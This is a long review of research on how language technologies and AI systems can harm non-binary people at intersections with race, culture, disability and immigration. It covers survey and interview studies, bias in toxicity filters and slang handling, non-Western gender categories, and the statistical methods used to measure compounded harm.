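*Inequities in access to mental health care at intersections of race/ethnicity* (Lisitza, 2024) used MAIHDA to study transgender and cisgender adults in the United States. The data covered 699,843 people who answered the Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey between July 2021 and May 2022. The survey asked whether they had needed counselling or therapy in the previous four weeks but had not received it. The study shows what MAIHDA can do with an unusually large sample, though it does not concern language technology.

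Lisitza sorted participants into 30 strata by crossing five racial and ethnic groups, two gender groups (masculine and feminine), and three groups that combined transgender or cisgender status with sexual orientation. Even in a survey this large, the smallest transgender stratum, Asian transfeminine people, had only 174 members.

The hypothesis was that transfeminine people of colour would have more unmet need than the separate effects of race, gender and being transgender would predict. For Black transfeminine people, the result was the opposite:

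| Stratum | People | Expected unmet need | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black transfeminine people | 204 | 24% | 18% |
| White transfeminine people | 2,473 | 25% | 20% |
| White transmasculine people | 3,828 | 19% | 24% |
| Hispanic transmasculine people | 823 | 19% | 24% |
| Black cisgender heterosexual women | 31,168 | 11% | 14% |

Lisitza's model multiplies the separate effects, so the choice of scale could matter here too, but the additive scale gives a similar answer for Black transfeminine people. The model's estimates were 12% for white cisgender heterosexual women, 14% for Black cisgender heterosexual women and 20% for white transfeminine people. Adding the differences of 2 and 8 percentage points to 12% gives an expected 22%, still higher than 18%.

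The lower figures for Black transfeminine people don't show that being Black protects them. Lisitza hesitates to call them a privilege and suggests that experiences of conversion therapy and psychiatric abuse may have made transfeminine people less likely to want mental health care. Someone who distrusts therapists may answer that they did not need one, and the survey then records no unmet need. Similarly, if a voice assistant fails someone so often that they stop using it, the company will record no further errors for that person.

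After adjustment for age, interactions accounted for only 8.7% of the variation between the 30 strata. Other research suggests that this is not unusual. *Depression at the intersection of race/ethnicity* (2024) used MAIHDA on American survey data and put interaction effects at 10.1% for depression in the past year and 16.5% for depression over a lifetime. The overall figure can be low even when one small stratum has a large interaction effect, as was the case for Black transfeminine people.

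The choice of control variables also affects the result. An earlier analysis of the same survey found no interaction between race and being transgender. Lisitza attributes the disagreement partly to that study's adjustments for income and insurance. If racism and transphobia keep people from getting care by making them poorer, comparing only people with the same income leaves out part of the harm.

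Lisitza did not use the survey's weights, because the Census Bureau may not have calculated them reliably for transgender people, so the percentages do not represent the US population. A more basic limitation for non-binary people is that participants could describe their current gender only as male, female, transgender or "none of these". If they chose either of the last two options, Lisitza had to classify them as masculine or feminine by their sex assigned at birth, and 73.0% of the transmasculine group had not said they were men. That group therefore mixes trans men with an unknown number of non-binary people, and no statistical model can separate them.

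## What have non-binary people said when asked about compounded harms?

Researchers can ask people about harm directly even when groups are too small for reliable statistics. In a 2021 survey by Dev and colleagues, 17 of 19 non-binary respondents could think of harms from language technology that another identity would compound. Their examples included race, disability and immigration. All 19 knew about AI and all but two were white, so much of what they said about race was informed guesswork about other people's experiences. Later surveys have reached larger and more varied groups, but researchers have mostly published comparisons of one identity at a time.

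### How the 2021 survey worked

Dev and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and through mailing lists at universities and other organisations. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and respondents could skip any question. Eight respondents were researchers, six were software engineers and five were students. Twelve called themselves trans, four were questioning their gender and two said they were not trans.

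Dev and colleagues wanted respondents who knew about AI and could therefore suggest harms without prompting. If you first show someone an example of biased software, you can't tell whether they would have thought of the problem alone. They planned the survey as the first in a series. Its main aim was to find out whether the questions worked, because nobody had surveyed non-binary people about language technology before.

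The researchers began by defining representational and allocational harm. Respondents then tried a name recogniser and a coreference system, both from the public toolkit AllenNLP, and Google Translate. For each, the researchers asked whether it could have an undesirable outcome for non-binary people, what the harm might be and how severe it was. On the severity scale, 1 meant "no impact on lives", 3 meant "noticeably negatively affects lives" and 5 meant "significantly hinders lives".

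Letting people experiment revealed failures that a researcher might not have thought to test. One respondent reported that Google Translate translated a French sentence about a woman and her wife as "she and his wife". Another gave the coreference system two sentences about a footballer, Alice Smith, whose pronoun was "they", and the system linked the pronoun to Smith's team.

The questions gave no examples of harm, but they were somewhat leading, because asking people whether they can think of a bad outcome encourages them to look for one.

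### Severity ratings for three tasks

Sixteen of the 19 respondents could think of an undesirable outcome for name recognition, 16 for coreference resolution and 17 for translation. Between 14 and 17 people rated each harm. The figures below follow from the percentages that Dev and colleagues published:

| Task | Kind of harm | People who rated it | Average severity | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
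| Name recognition | Representational | 17 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Name recognition | Allocational | 16 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Coreference resolution | Representational | 17 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Coreference resolution | Allocational | 14 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Machine translation | Representational | 17 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Machine translation | Allocational | 15 | 3.5 | 8 |

Translation had the highest average for both kinds of harm. However, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would have moved an average by about a quarter of a point, so the gap between translation and coreference resolution could easily be chance. The gap between translation and name recognition is more convincing for representational harm. When respondents ranked the three tasks by their worst realistic use, eight put translation first for representational harm and ten put name recognition last.

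They disagreed much more about the allocational harm of name recognition, which six people ranked as the most harmful of the three tasks and seven as the least. The rankings may depend on the use people had in mind, since someone picturing a résumé scanner would probably answer differently from someone picturing a tool that indexes news articles.

The most serious translation examples involved more than gender. Respondents imagined a non-binary person losing a visa because of mistranslated evidence, and a clinic failing to ask a patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug because its messaging system had translated the patient's details with male terms. Someone fluent in the local language would rarely need translation in either situation. In another example that depended on both language and gender, a respondent said that *kathoey*, an accepted word for trans people in Thailand, becomes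 "ladyboy" in English, which the respondent would find extremely offensive.

Respondents also discussed policing, where they thought that software which mishandled singular "they" could flag a message as false or self-contradictory.

### The examples of compounded harm

Near the end of the survey, Dev and colleagues asked whether respondents could think of cases where harms "are compounded for non-binary individuals with particular intersecting identities". Seventeen said yes and two said no. The researchers then asked for the identities, an example of a harmful use for each and a severity rating. The examples they published were:

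| Other identity | What respondents thought could happen |
|---|---|
| Having a non-Western name | Problems with coreference resolution get worse. |
| Coming from another culture | Translation fails because the person's gender does not match the non-binary categories that English speakers use. |
| Belonging to a racial minority in a Western society | Data samples misrepresent the person's group or contain too few of its members. |
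| Not being white | Police use of language models leads to more misgendering and related harms. |
| Having poor access to healthcare because of race, immigration status or limited English | Medical harms get worse. |
| Speaking little of a language | The person uses machine translation more, and so encounters its errors more regularly. |
| Being neurodivergent | Some neurodivergent people describe themselves in words that others consider dehumanising. A model may then be even less likely to recognise their identity as real and human. |
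| Having certain disabilities | The person relies on speech-to-text software, which may not recognise their pronouns. |

Respondents also named class, body size, religion, nationality, sexual or romantic orientation, age and education level, but Dev and colleagues list these without examples. They don't report severity scores for compounded harms or how many people gave each answer.

The harms in these examples arise in different ways. In the translation and speech-to-text examples, people have greater exposure to errors. The examples about non-Western names and police software suggest a higher error rate, which a test could confirm or rule out. In healthcare, the same mistake may do more damage to someone who finds it hard to see a doctor again. The example about neurodivergent people comes closest to a different kind of harm, because it concerns how a model interprets what people say about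 themselves.

The survey did not define "compounded", so the 17 people who said yes may have meant different things by it. A respondent could reasonably have said yes to the example about non-Western names even if the effects of gender and name only added together. The answers therefore can't show whether any of these harms is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

The figure of 17 out of 19 is also of limited use. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of non-binary people who know about AI, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 97%. More importantly, the question measured how many people could imagine a compounded harm, which most people who know how these systems work could probably do. The examples they gave are more useful, as hypotheses for later research.

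### Whose experience the answers describe

At most two respondents could have answered about race from their own experience as a person of colour, and none from experience as a Black, Indigenous or Latinx person.

Immigration is less clear. Ten respondents came from the United States and 12 lived there, so at least two had moved to the country. The demographic questions covered gender, pronouns, sexual orientation, ethnicity, country, occupation and familiarity with AI, but not disability, religion, class or age, so there is no way to tell which respondents had those identities. The neurodivergent example could have come from a neurodivergent person or from someone who had read about the subject.

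Dev and colleagues say that respondents described harms they had experienced because of their gender and brainstormed harms that could affect others. The list of compounded harms does not separate the two.

Conjecture by people who understand the technology still has some value. If a résumé scanner rejects someone because it doesn't recognise their name, the applicant will probably never find out why, whereas a software engineer can predict the failure from how the system works. But an engineer is less likely than the people affected to know which failures they already work around, or which ones hurt most.

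Dev and colleagues acknowledge that their approach limited the survey to people of a particular ethnicity, class and level of English. They want future surveys to include people who don't know about AI or aren't fluent in English, the groups that most of their examples of compounded harms describe.

### A similar survey about image generators

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) similarly surveyed 35 non-cisgender people about software that makes pictures from written descriptions. Of the respondents, 71% were non-binary and 85% were trans. All had some familiarity with AI, and 30 were white. On average, they rated the software's potential harm as moderate, and they mentioned far more representational harms than allocational ones.

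The survey was not designed to compare combinations of identities, but one of four follow-up interviewees worried that image generators would fail to show Indigenous non-cisgender people as "normal" and would put them in religious clothing. Ungless and colleagues had also tested three image generators with the term "two-spirit", which some Indigenous people in North America use for their identity. The images typically showed people in something like "traditional" Indigenous American dress, and many were cartoonish or very abstract. About 14% contained nudity or implied nudity, significantly more than for words such as "woman" or "man" alone.

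A general question about harm to non-cisgender people might never have brought up religious clothing, but the interview could not show how often the software produced such pictures. The two methods together provide stronger evidence than either alone, though that evidence is about image generators rather than language systems.

Ungless and colleagues also suspect that their recruitment put off some people with several marginalised identities. They point out that bias and exclusion can make women of colour, for example, doubt their own expertise, so a person of colour may be less likely to volunteer for a survey of people "familiar with AI" than a white person with the same experience. Some people may also have been unable to take part without pay. The 2021 survey had the same entry requirement and offered no pay, so its design may partly explain its lack of Black respondents.

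The researchers hoped that having a non-cisgender interviewer would help participants speak openly, but they thought that the interviewer being white and Western might have limited what participants felt comfortable discussing.

### What other methods can find

Researchers can also hold workshops, where several people discuss a system or try it out together. In a bias bounty, an organisation rewards people for finding harmful outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing models, and community members can help to write it. These methods are good at finding different things:

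| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open survey | Harms the researchers had not thought of | How often those harms happen |
| Interview or workshop | What an error led to, and why it mattered | Combinations of identities that no participant has |
| Community-written benchmark | Whether a model repeats stereotypes that members know about | Harm that depends on how people use the output |
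| Bias bounty | Harmful outputs that other people can reproduce | Problems known mainly to people without the time or confidence to take part |
| Collection of incident reports | Harms that have already happened | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |
| Large attitude survey | Differences in trust between groups | The particular harms behind the distrust |

WinoQueer (2023), a well-known community benchmark, tests language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people in general. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that have found biased output. However, community involvement does not automatically make a benchmark intersectional. If one group writes items about non-binary people and another writes items about Black people, the combined test may contain nothing about Black non-binary people. Somebody has to write items about the combination,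 and it should probably be someone with both identities.

Incident reports avoid relying on imagined harms. In *Why AI Harms Can’t Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) analysed about 5,300 reports of AI harm. They observe that AI risk assessments still treat identities in isolation, with exceptions that focus almost entirely on race and gender. An assessor who followed that pattern would overlook most of the identities that the 2021 respondents named, including religion, body size and age.

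However, people can only report incidents they recognise. A non-binary immigrant who can't read a translated letter well enough to notice the wrong pronoun will not report the error. An open survey of immigrants would also miss it unless a researcher first explained the translation to them.

Larger surveys often include non-binary people but don't analyse their answers separately. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of people who work in AI, the researchers merged non-binary, genderfluid, agender and several other genders to reach a minimum group size of 30. Only 25 participants said they were trans, which was too few to analyse as a group. When the researchers looked at intersections, they reduced each identity to a majority and a minority, so the survey can't show what happens to non-binary people of a particular race.

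### Attitudes to AI in the Michigan survey

Researchers at the University of Michigan addressed the problem of small groups differently, by deliberately recruiting more people from them. Their survey combined a nationally representative US sample with extra trans, non-binary and disabled people and people from racial minorities (Haimson, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, 2025). It had 742 participants in total (University of Michigan School of Information, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

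The project grew out of interviews that Haimson's team held with transgender people about augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world. The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?* reports that participants kept bringing up their distrust of AI although nobody had asked about it. This is good evidence that the concern was their own. The interviews couldn't show whether trans people were more sceptical of AI than anyone else, but the larger survey could.

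Its questions were about AI in general: whether people thought it would improve their lives or work, whether they saw it positively and whether they expected to use it. Non-binary people had the most negative attitudes. Transgender people as a whole, including trans men and trans women, were also more negative than cisgender people. Disabled people were more negative than non-disabled people, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions.

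Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), an article on a local news site, reports average attitudes towards AI of 3.84 for non-binary people, 4.12 for transgender people, 4.96 for women and 5.32 for men on a 7-point scale. If these figures are right, non-binary participants were close to neutral on average, and the gap is largely because other people were favourable.

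By contrast, people of color, and Black participants in particular, were more positive about AI than white participants. Haimson warns that this does not mean AI works well for Black communities, and suggests that it may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful attitude to technology. Distrust is therefore an unreliable measure of harm, since it would imply that AI harms white people more than Black people, despite extensive research on racial bias in hiring software and surveillance.

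We also can't infer from the group averages what Black non-binary people think. Their views might fall between those of Black participants and those of non-binary participants, as adding the effects together would suggest, or their experiences of AI might make them the most sceptical group. The published summaries give results for gender, race and disability separately, with no figures for people who are both Black and non-binary or both disabled and non-binary.

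Belonging to more than one racial group may affect attitudes toward AI. Many multiracial participants had reservations about it, and Haimson told The Advocate that people who don't fit standard categories for gender or race may distrust a technology that sorts everything into categories. This explanation is plausible for both non-binary and multiracial people, but the attitude questions did not test it.

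### Why people turn to chatbots anyway

Hobbs and colleagues asked when LGBTQ+ people would use a chatbot for advice on mental health, relationships, or gender and sexual health. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 73 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received $10. Sixty participants were LGBTQ+, 21 were transgender and 15 were non-binary. The group was more varied than in 2021, with 19 Black participants and 18 disabled participants.

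A third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of LGBTQ+ participants who were not transgender and 83.3% of everyone else. The researchers also asked whether participants had used a chatbot in each of 15 situations, such as preparing for a new sexual experience. LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have done so than non-LGBTQ+ participants. The uncertainty range ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, so the size of the difference is very unclear.

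These comparisons don't combine gender with race or disability, and 15 non-binary participants were too few to split further. In the more revealing written answers, one non-binary transgender participant explained that their friends neither understood nor shared their transgender identity and were also "thin and lean". The participant was describing how body size, which the 2021 respondents had named as an intersecting identity, could combine with gender to leave them without anyone to ask.

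Another participant, a lesbian living in a rural, religious area, had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary. She expected it to give her better information than the people around her, who might be biased. Several participants said they used chatbots because they could not afford a professional. In each case, something besides gender or sexuality made the person more dependent on the software.

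People who depend on a chatbot are more exposed to its mistakes, but the chatbot also helped these people. One transgender participant valued chatbots but avoided mentioning his gender to them because he feared that a government might use the record to track trans people. Researchers who surveyed people only about harm would miss why they accept such risks, and the results might lead a developer to withdraw a feature that isolated people rely on.

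The survey has limitations. It was in English, Prolific users tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and people's accounts of their chatbot use may be inaccurate. However, the researchers adapted some questions from existing measures of minority stress, including one written specifically for LGBT people of color. Such a measure can cover experiences that separate questions about race and gender would leave out.

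### When people disagree about how bad a harm is

An average severity rating can hide strong disagreement, even among people who share a gender identity. In the 2021 survey, 15 people rated the severity of allocational harm from translation, and the average was 3.5. Five people gave it a 5, three gave it a 4, three gave it a 3, three gave it a 2 and one gave it a 1.

Ungless and colleagues found a similar split when they asked about possible fixes for image generators. Putting warnings on pictures that might offend got a low average score, but the answers fell into two clusters, one of which was fairly satisfied with the idea. People can disagree about how much a system's output matters even when they agree on what it produced. Two people who labelled the same 100 images mostly agreed about what was in them, with a score of 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1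 is perfect.

Part of the reason may be that raters know different things about the consequences. Suppose 100 people rate an error in which a translation service changes "they" to "she" halfway through a visa application. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Raters | Number | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women who are not immigrants | 80 | 2 |
| Non-binary people who are not immigrants | 10 | 3 |
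| Immigrant men and women | 8 | 3 |
| Non-binary immigrants | 2 | 5 |

The two raters who could face this exact situation gave it the highest possible score, 5. Adding the separate effects of being non-binary and being an immigrant would predict a 4 from them, so the combination accounts for the extra point. The average across all raters is 2.24, which suggests a minor problem, but most of them have either never applied for a visa or never needed a pronoun that software gets wrong.

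A statistical model can separate these influences by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = severity of the item + rater's general strictness + effect of each identity + effect of the combination + chance

To estimate how strictly a person rates harm, researchers need that person to rate many items, including some unrelated to their identity. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether someone who gives an error a 5 finds it especially harmful or gives everything a 5. In the 2021 survey, each person gave at most six severity scores across the three tasks, probably with different examples in mind, so researchers could not have estimated strictness from these scores.

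Hobbs and colleagues used a related model to study chatbot use rather than harm. It accounted for some participants using chatbots more than others overall, and for answers varying from question to question. They compared participants by LGBTQ+ status and by transgender status. To study combined identities, they would have needed to add an effect for each combination and have enough people in each one to estimate it. With two non-binary immigrants, as in the invented example, the model would pull their rating of 5 towards 4.

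A model can detect that a group gives different ratings, but not why. Non-binary immigrants might rate the visa error higher because they know what an official could do with an inconsistent application, and rate other errors lower because they are used to them. Someone whose translation app misgenders them every day may give one more wrong pronoun a 2, while someone who has never seen the error gives it a 4. Researchers who ranked harms by average rating would then give low priority to an error that affects the first person most.

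## How do race and culture change the harms?

Race and culture can change how a language system treats a non-binary person in several ways. A content filter may penalise both the dialect someone writes in and the queer words they use. A system may have no accurate term for a gender from outside the West, or may fail to connect an unfamiliar name with an unfamiliar pronoun. When nobody mentions race, a model may picture a white person. Researchers have some evidence for most of these problems separately, but very little that compares people who face two of them with people who face one. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, come closest. They found that small language models handled African-American and Latine queer slang worse than other queer slang. ("Latine" is a gender-neutral form of "Latino".)

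### How a filter could penalise a writer twice

A toxicity filter learns from posts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and training gives the most weight to the features that best predict those labels. The filter usually has no information about who wrote a post or why, so it can rely on features that have nothing to do with abuse.

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. People who label posts to train hate speech filters may mistake ordinary sentences in the dialect for rude ones if they don't know it well. Maarten Sap and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2019 with *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They found that annotators were more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive, and that classifiers trained on those labels picked up the same bias.

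Reclaimed words cause similar trouble. "Queer" was long an insult, and many of the people it targeted now use it proudly. If most training posts that contain such a word are abusive, the filter will learn to treat the word itself as abuse.

Suppose a Black non-binary writer uses both. A simple filter adds up a weight for each feature of a post and converts the total, s, into a toxicity score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). With invented weights of 1.5 for the dialect and 2 for the reclaimed word, four harmless posts would score as follows:

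| Post contains | Total (s) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 5% |
| African American English | −1.5 | 18% |
| A reclaimed word | −1 | 27% |
| Both | 0.5 | 62% |

Adding the separate effects would give the last post a score of about 40%, but it scores 62%, even though the filter has no special rule for posts that combine reclaimed words and dialect. If the platform hides posts scoring above 50%, only that post is hidden. Someone who tested reclaimed words only in white writers' posts, and dialect only in posts without those words, would find nothing hidden.

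One feature can add little if the other already produces a high score. If the reclaimed word alone produced a score of 95%, the dialect could add at most five points. Most current filters are also neural networks, which respond to combinations of words less predictably than this example suggests. Only a test comparing posts with the reclaimed word, the dialect, both, and neither could show how the two features combine, and nobody seems to have run one on a real filter.

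### What happens to reclaimed words

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed test of reclaimed words. The researchers turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs, from "queer" to much more offensive words. Six trans and non-binary annotators then judged whether posts would be harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the writer did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

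None of the five systems tested could reliably make that distinction. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful posts by members of the targeted group, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Two dedicated toxicity filters, Perspective and Detoxify, also flagged many harmless posts by group members and caught fewer than half of the harmful posts by outsiders. A platform that relied on these filters could hide someone's account of being called a slur and leave up the post that used the slur against them.

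The language models' scores seemed to depend more on the slur than on the sentence around it. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. Telling the models that the writer belonged to the group helped only a little. Giving them four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the share of LLaMA 2's flags that were correct from 19% to 40%.

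Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the systems scored worst on 464 posts whose wording made the writer's group membership clear, for example by saying "some of us". This is partly because so few of those posts were harmful (about 15 would fit the published figures) that a few dozen false alarms would outnumber the correct flags. The researchers had also picked tweets that Detoxify already rated as highly toxic, so the error rates are probably higher than for ordinary tweets. All five systems tested are now old.

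The study did not vary dialect or race. Four of the six annotators answered questions about their background. Two were white, one was South Asian and one was Black Latino Caribbean. Black and white queer people may disagree about which words their communities have reclaimed, but six annotators are too few to show this.

### Queer slang with Black and Latine roots

Much of what people now call queer slang began with Black queer people. Veloso and colleagues give "shade", "realness" and "slay" as examples of words coined by African-American drag and trans communities. A filter that flags these words could therefore affect Black queer writers more than others, even if it handled African American grammar correctly.

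Researchers collected 3,405 harmless sentences with queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. They measured how well small language models, trained on 25 different mixes of text, could predict the sentences. The models did worst on non-binary slang and drag slang. With every training mix, they also did worse on slang from African-American and Latine communities than on slang with no stated ethnicity.

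That comparison stays within queer slang, but a test of compounding also needs Black slang with no queer connection, which the researchers did not include. If the models predicted that slang equally badly, the gap would come from race or dialect alone. The comparison is also between words rather than writers, and many white people say "slay".

Annotators had judged all of the same sentences harmless, so every one that a filter marked as toxic was a false alarm. One filter, HateBERT, marked 31.16% as toxic, and another, from a project called Dolma, marked 7.81%. HateBERT gave its highest toxicity scores to bisexual women's slang, while Dolma's filter gave its highest to gay men's. Both gave high scores to some drag expressions, such as "throw shade". Veloso and colleagues see this as bias against Black and Latine communities, but that conclusion depends on the history of the words, because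 they did not compare posts by people of different races.

Dolma's filter cleans text for training language models, so a false alarm can remove a harmless sentence from the training data. If this happens often to Black queer slang, later models will learn less about it, which is one way the cycle of erasure could affect some non-binary people more than others.

Newer and larger models can define most of these words. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) asked four models to define queer terms from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary. In a manual check of 50 answers per condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% correctly when the prompt gave only the term, and all of them when the prompt also mentioned queer slang and included an example sentence. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64% to 90%.

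Terms that queer people share with other communities, such as speakers of African American English, got the lowest scores on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the category also included words from fan communities, and the scores measured similarity to a reference definition, so a correct answer in different words could lose points. When read by hand, some definitions got the meaning right but left out a term's connection to African-American or Latinx queer communities, so a user could learn what the word means without learning who originated it.

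### Genders that "non-binary" may misdescribe

"Non-binary" describes a person's gender in relation to two others, man and woman. Some cultures have gender categories that work differently. Hijras are a South Asian community with its own households, teachers and rituals, and most of them were raised as boys. Muxes are Zapotec people in southern Mexico, also usually raised as boys, who take on roles associated with women or combine them with men's roles. *Kathoey* is a Thai word that often refers to trans women and sometimes to feminine gay men. Two-Spirit is an umbrella term that Indigenous people in North America adopted in 1990 for a range of identities and roles, many of them specific to one nation.

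Some kathoeys, hijras and Two-Spirit people might also call themselves non-binary. But a system that labels a kathoey non-binary misgenders her if she sees herself as a woman. Calling a hijra non-binary can leave out their membership of a community, which may matter as much to them as their inner sense of gender. Two-Spirit can refer to sexuality or a ceremonial role as well as gender.

People also combine these words with Western ones. In a study of safety and technology, one Filipina American participant gave her gender as "Trans Femme/Trans Woman/Bakla", the last being a Filipino category. A form or fairness test built on the three options "man", "woman" and "non-binary" would be an improvement for many people, but it would still have no accurate place for *bakla*.

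A system that translates *hijra* into English can keep the original word, which many readers won't know, or write "transgender woman", which is wrong for some hijras. A respondent to the 2021 survey reported that *kathoey* was changed to "ladyboy", which is worse than either option, but one report doesn't show how often current systems do this.

Bengali pronouns do not mark gender. *'Since Lawyers are Males..'* (2024), a study of Hindi text from language models, describes how a model translating a Bengali sentence about someone's job may choose "he" or "she" based on stereotypes about the job. If the sentence were about a hijra, the translation could assign a gender that the writer never mentioned. The study also argues that models fail to reflect Indian ideas of gender because their training data is mostly Western, and it says that caste and religion also influence gender in India. A test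 that combines only gender and race would therefore miss the effects of caste.

Research on queer people and language technology has the same gap. In the review by Weber and colleagues, 76.7% of the 86 papers dealt with English, and 20 of the 35 languages appeared in only one paper each. All but one of the translation studies paired English with another language. The review also mentions a recurring competition in India to build speech recognition for underrepresented groups, including transgender people. The organisers included transgender speakers, but none of the resulting papers discussed gender or being transgender, and nobody used the data to test whether the software worked differently for these speakers.

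Image generators provide the clearest evidence of how a model portrays one of these categories, although this evidence comes from 2022 models and concerns pictures, not text. Ungless and colleagues found that prompts with "two-spirit" often produced pairs of people, perhaps because the models processed "two" as a number. These images had the lowest average realism score of any group, at 2.2, compared with 2.7 for prompts such as "woman" or "man". Prompts with "latinx" scored highest, at 2.8, so the models did not do worse on every term associated with people of colour. However, "latinx" is also a common label for a whole population, and many of the people in training pictures with that label were probably cisgender.

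### Names from outside the West

If a non-binary person has a non-Western name, both the name and the pronouns may be rare in the training text, which could make it hard for a coreference system to connect them. In the sentence "Harpreet told Emily that xe had found xyr passport", a system that recognises "Emily" as a person more reliably than "Harpreet", and can't interpret "xe", might link the pronoun to Emily. "He" or "she" would at least indicate that the pronoun refers to a person.

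Respondents in 2021 predicted that non-Western names would make coreference problems worse. The mechanism is plausible, but direct evidence is hard to find. The account of coreference research by Weber and colleagues covers neopronouns and the harm of separating someone's name from their pronouns, but not where names come from.

Researchers could run the missing experiment simply, by using the same sentences with Western and non-Western names and with "she", "they" and "xe". They could then check whether the error rate for a non-Western name with "xe" is higher than the separate effects of name and pronoun predict. The names would need to be equally common in the training data, or researchers might mistake an effect of rarity for an effect of culture. The distinction would matter to a developer, who could fix a rarity problem by adding more names, but it would matter less to Harpreet, whose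 passport record is wrong in either case.

Culture also affects which gender a name suggests. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, and many Sikh first names, including Harpreet, are used by people of any gender. Weber and colleagues cite criticism of researchers who use names as a proxy for gender. Because the method allows only two answers, it is always wrong for non-binary people, and it may also misclassify men and women whose names come from another culture.

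### Whom models imagine when nobody mentions race

Most of the images that Ungless and colleagues examined included no non-white people. The researchers connect this to the media's wider tendency to show non-binary people as white. A Black non-binary person who asks for a picture of "a non-binary person" may have to add "Black" to see anyone like themselves, whereas a white non-binary person does not have to specify their race.

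Text models can also treat some groups as the default. Weber and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Devinney and colleagues that found this when it analysed social bias in large language models by race, gender, transness (whether someone is trans) and religion. The biases followed existing differences in social power. Weber and colleagues single the study out because, unlike most research on subgroups, it relates its results to power. However, they describe its dimensions as additive, so it probably can't show whether the harm to someone outside several defaults is more than the sum of the separate harms.

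*Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that, of the gender, race and religion groups it tested, only men, white people and non-religious people faced no bias. Trans women faced the most bias of any gender group. The jobs that models suggested for a white trans woman included social media manager, copywriter and graphic designer. The gender results cover trans women and trans men but not non-binary people.

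Most tests of this kind name the identity in the prompt, so they cannot detect what a model assumes by default. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues point out in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* that earlier research on generative models mainly worked this way. A model could write equally respectful stories about "a Black non-binary teacher" and "a white non-binary teacher", and still make almost every teacher white when the prompt says only "a non-binary teacher". To detect this, researchers have to leave race unspecified and see which race the model assigns.

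Naming the majority group can also distort a comparison. People rarely write "straight man" instead of "man", and Weber and colleagues warn that such unnatural phrases may give unreliable results. "White non-binary person" has the same problem. If the unusual wording affects a model's output, the measured gap between white and Black non-binary people may be too small or too large.

A white default is mainly a representational harm in a story, but the harm can be more practical in advice. Someone who asks a chatbot how to look more androgynous might get suggestions for hair unlike their own, and someone who asks how to deal with harassment might get a plan that assumes the police will help.

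### What trans and non-binary people of colour describe

The last assumption would not hold for many of the people interviewed for *Navigating Safety and Technology* (Starks, Thach and colleagues, 2026). The study covers transgender Black, Indigenous, and People of Color (TBIPOC), a term it uses to include non-binary people. Between June and November 2023, Starks held 22 interviews with people in the United States. About half of the participants were non-binary, 68% were Black, 36% were Asian and 14% were Indigenous, with some in more than one group. The interviews covered phones, social media and safety apps rather than language models, but the participants could speak from experience about combinations of identities that the 2021 respondents mostly had to imagine.

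Ororo, a Black non-binary participant, said strangers usually take Ororo for a cisgender woman. That spares Ororo most transphobic violence but not misogynoir, the combined racism and sexism that Black women face. This harm depends on being Black, being non-binary and looking like a woman to others, all at once. A survey that asked only about transphobia would record little or none of it, and a survey of Black women might leave Ororo out.

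Cass, who is Afro-Indigenous and non-binary, described verbal abuse that compared them unfavourably with white cisgender feminine people. The insult targeted race and gender together, so counting racist and transphobic remarks separately would miss how it combined the two. Cass also said that a tweet about their identity could bring "a horde of bigots and trolls". Filters that miss slurs from outsiders and flag reclaimed words would be a poor defence against them, although the study did not test any filters.

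Many participants, especially those whom others took for cisgender women, first answered "no" or "I'm privileged" when Starks asked about trans-related violence. They then described harassment, constant misgendering and pressure to hide who they were, which a yes/no questionnaire would have missed. Starks and colleagues argue that playing down such harm is part of safety labor, their term for the mental and emotional work of judging risks and coping with being misidentified.

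Starks is Black, trans and non-binary, and many participants said they were relieved not to have to explain themselves. As a result, they probably gave fuller accounts than the white interviewer in the image-generator study could have obtained from people of colour. The sample still isn't representative, because participants often joined through one another's networks and few were trans men or Latine. There was also no white comparison group, so the interviews can show how race and gender combine in particular incidents but not how much more often those incidents happen.

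Participants had found their own ways to use their phones for safety. They shared their locations, sent friends coded messages and used ride-hailing apps to leave quickly. Erik, a Black non-binary participant, had set his phone to text his mother and best friend when he shook it. Several distrusted the police because officers might misgender them or treat them as suspects. For them, an app that detected a distress message and automatically called the police could make a dangerous situation worse. Ororo wanted a button that would alert trained people nearby instead.

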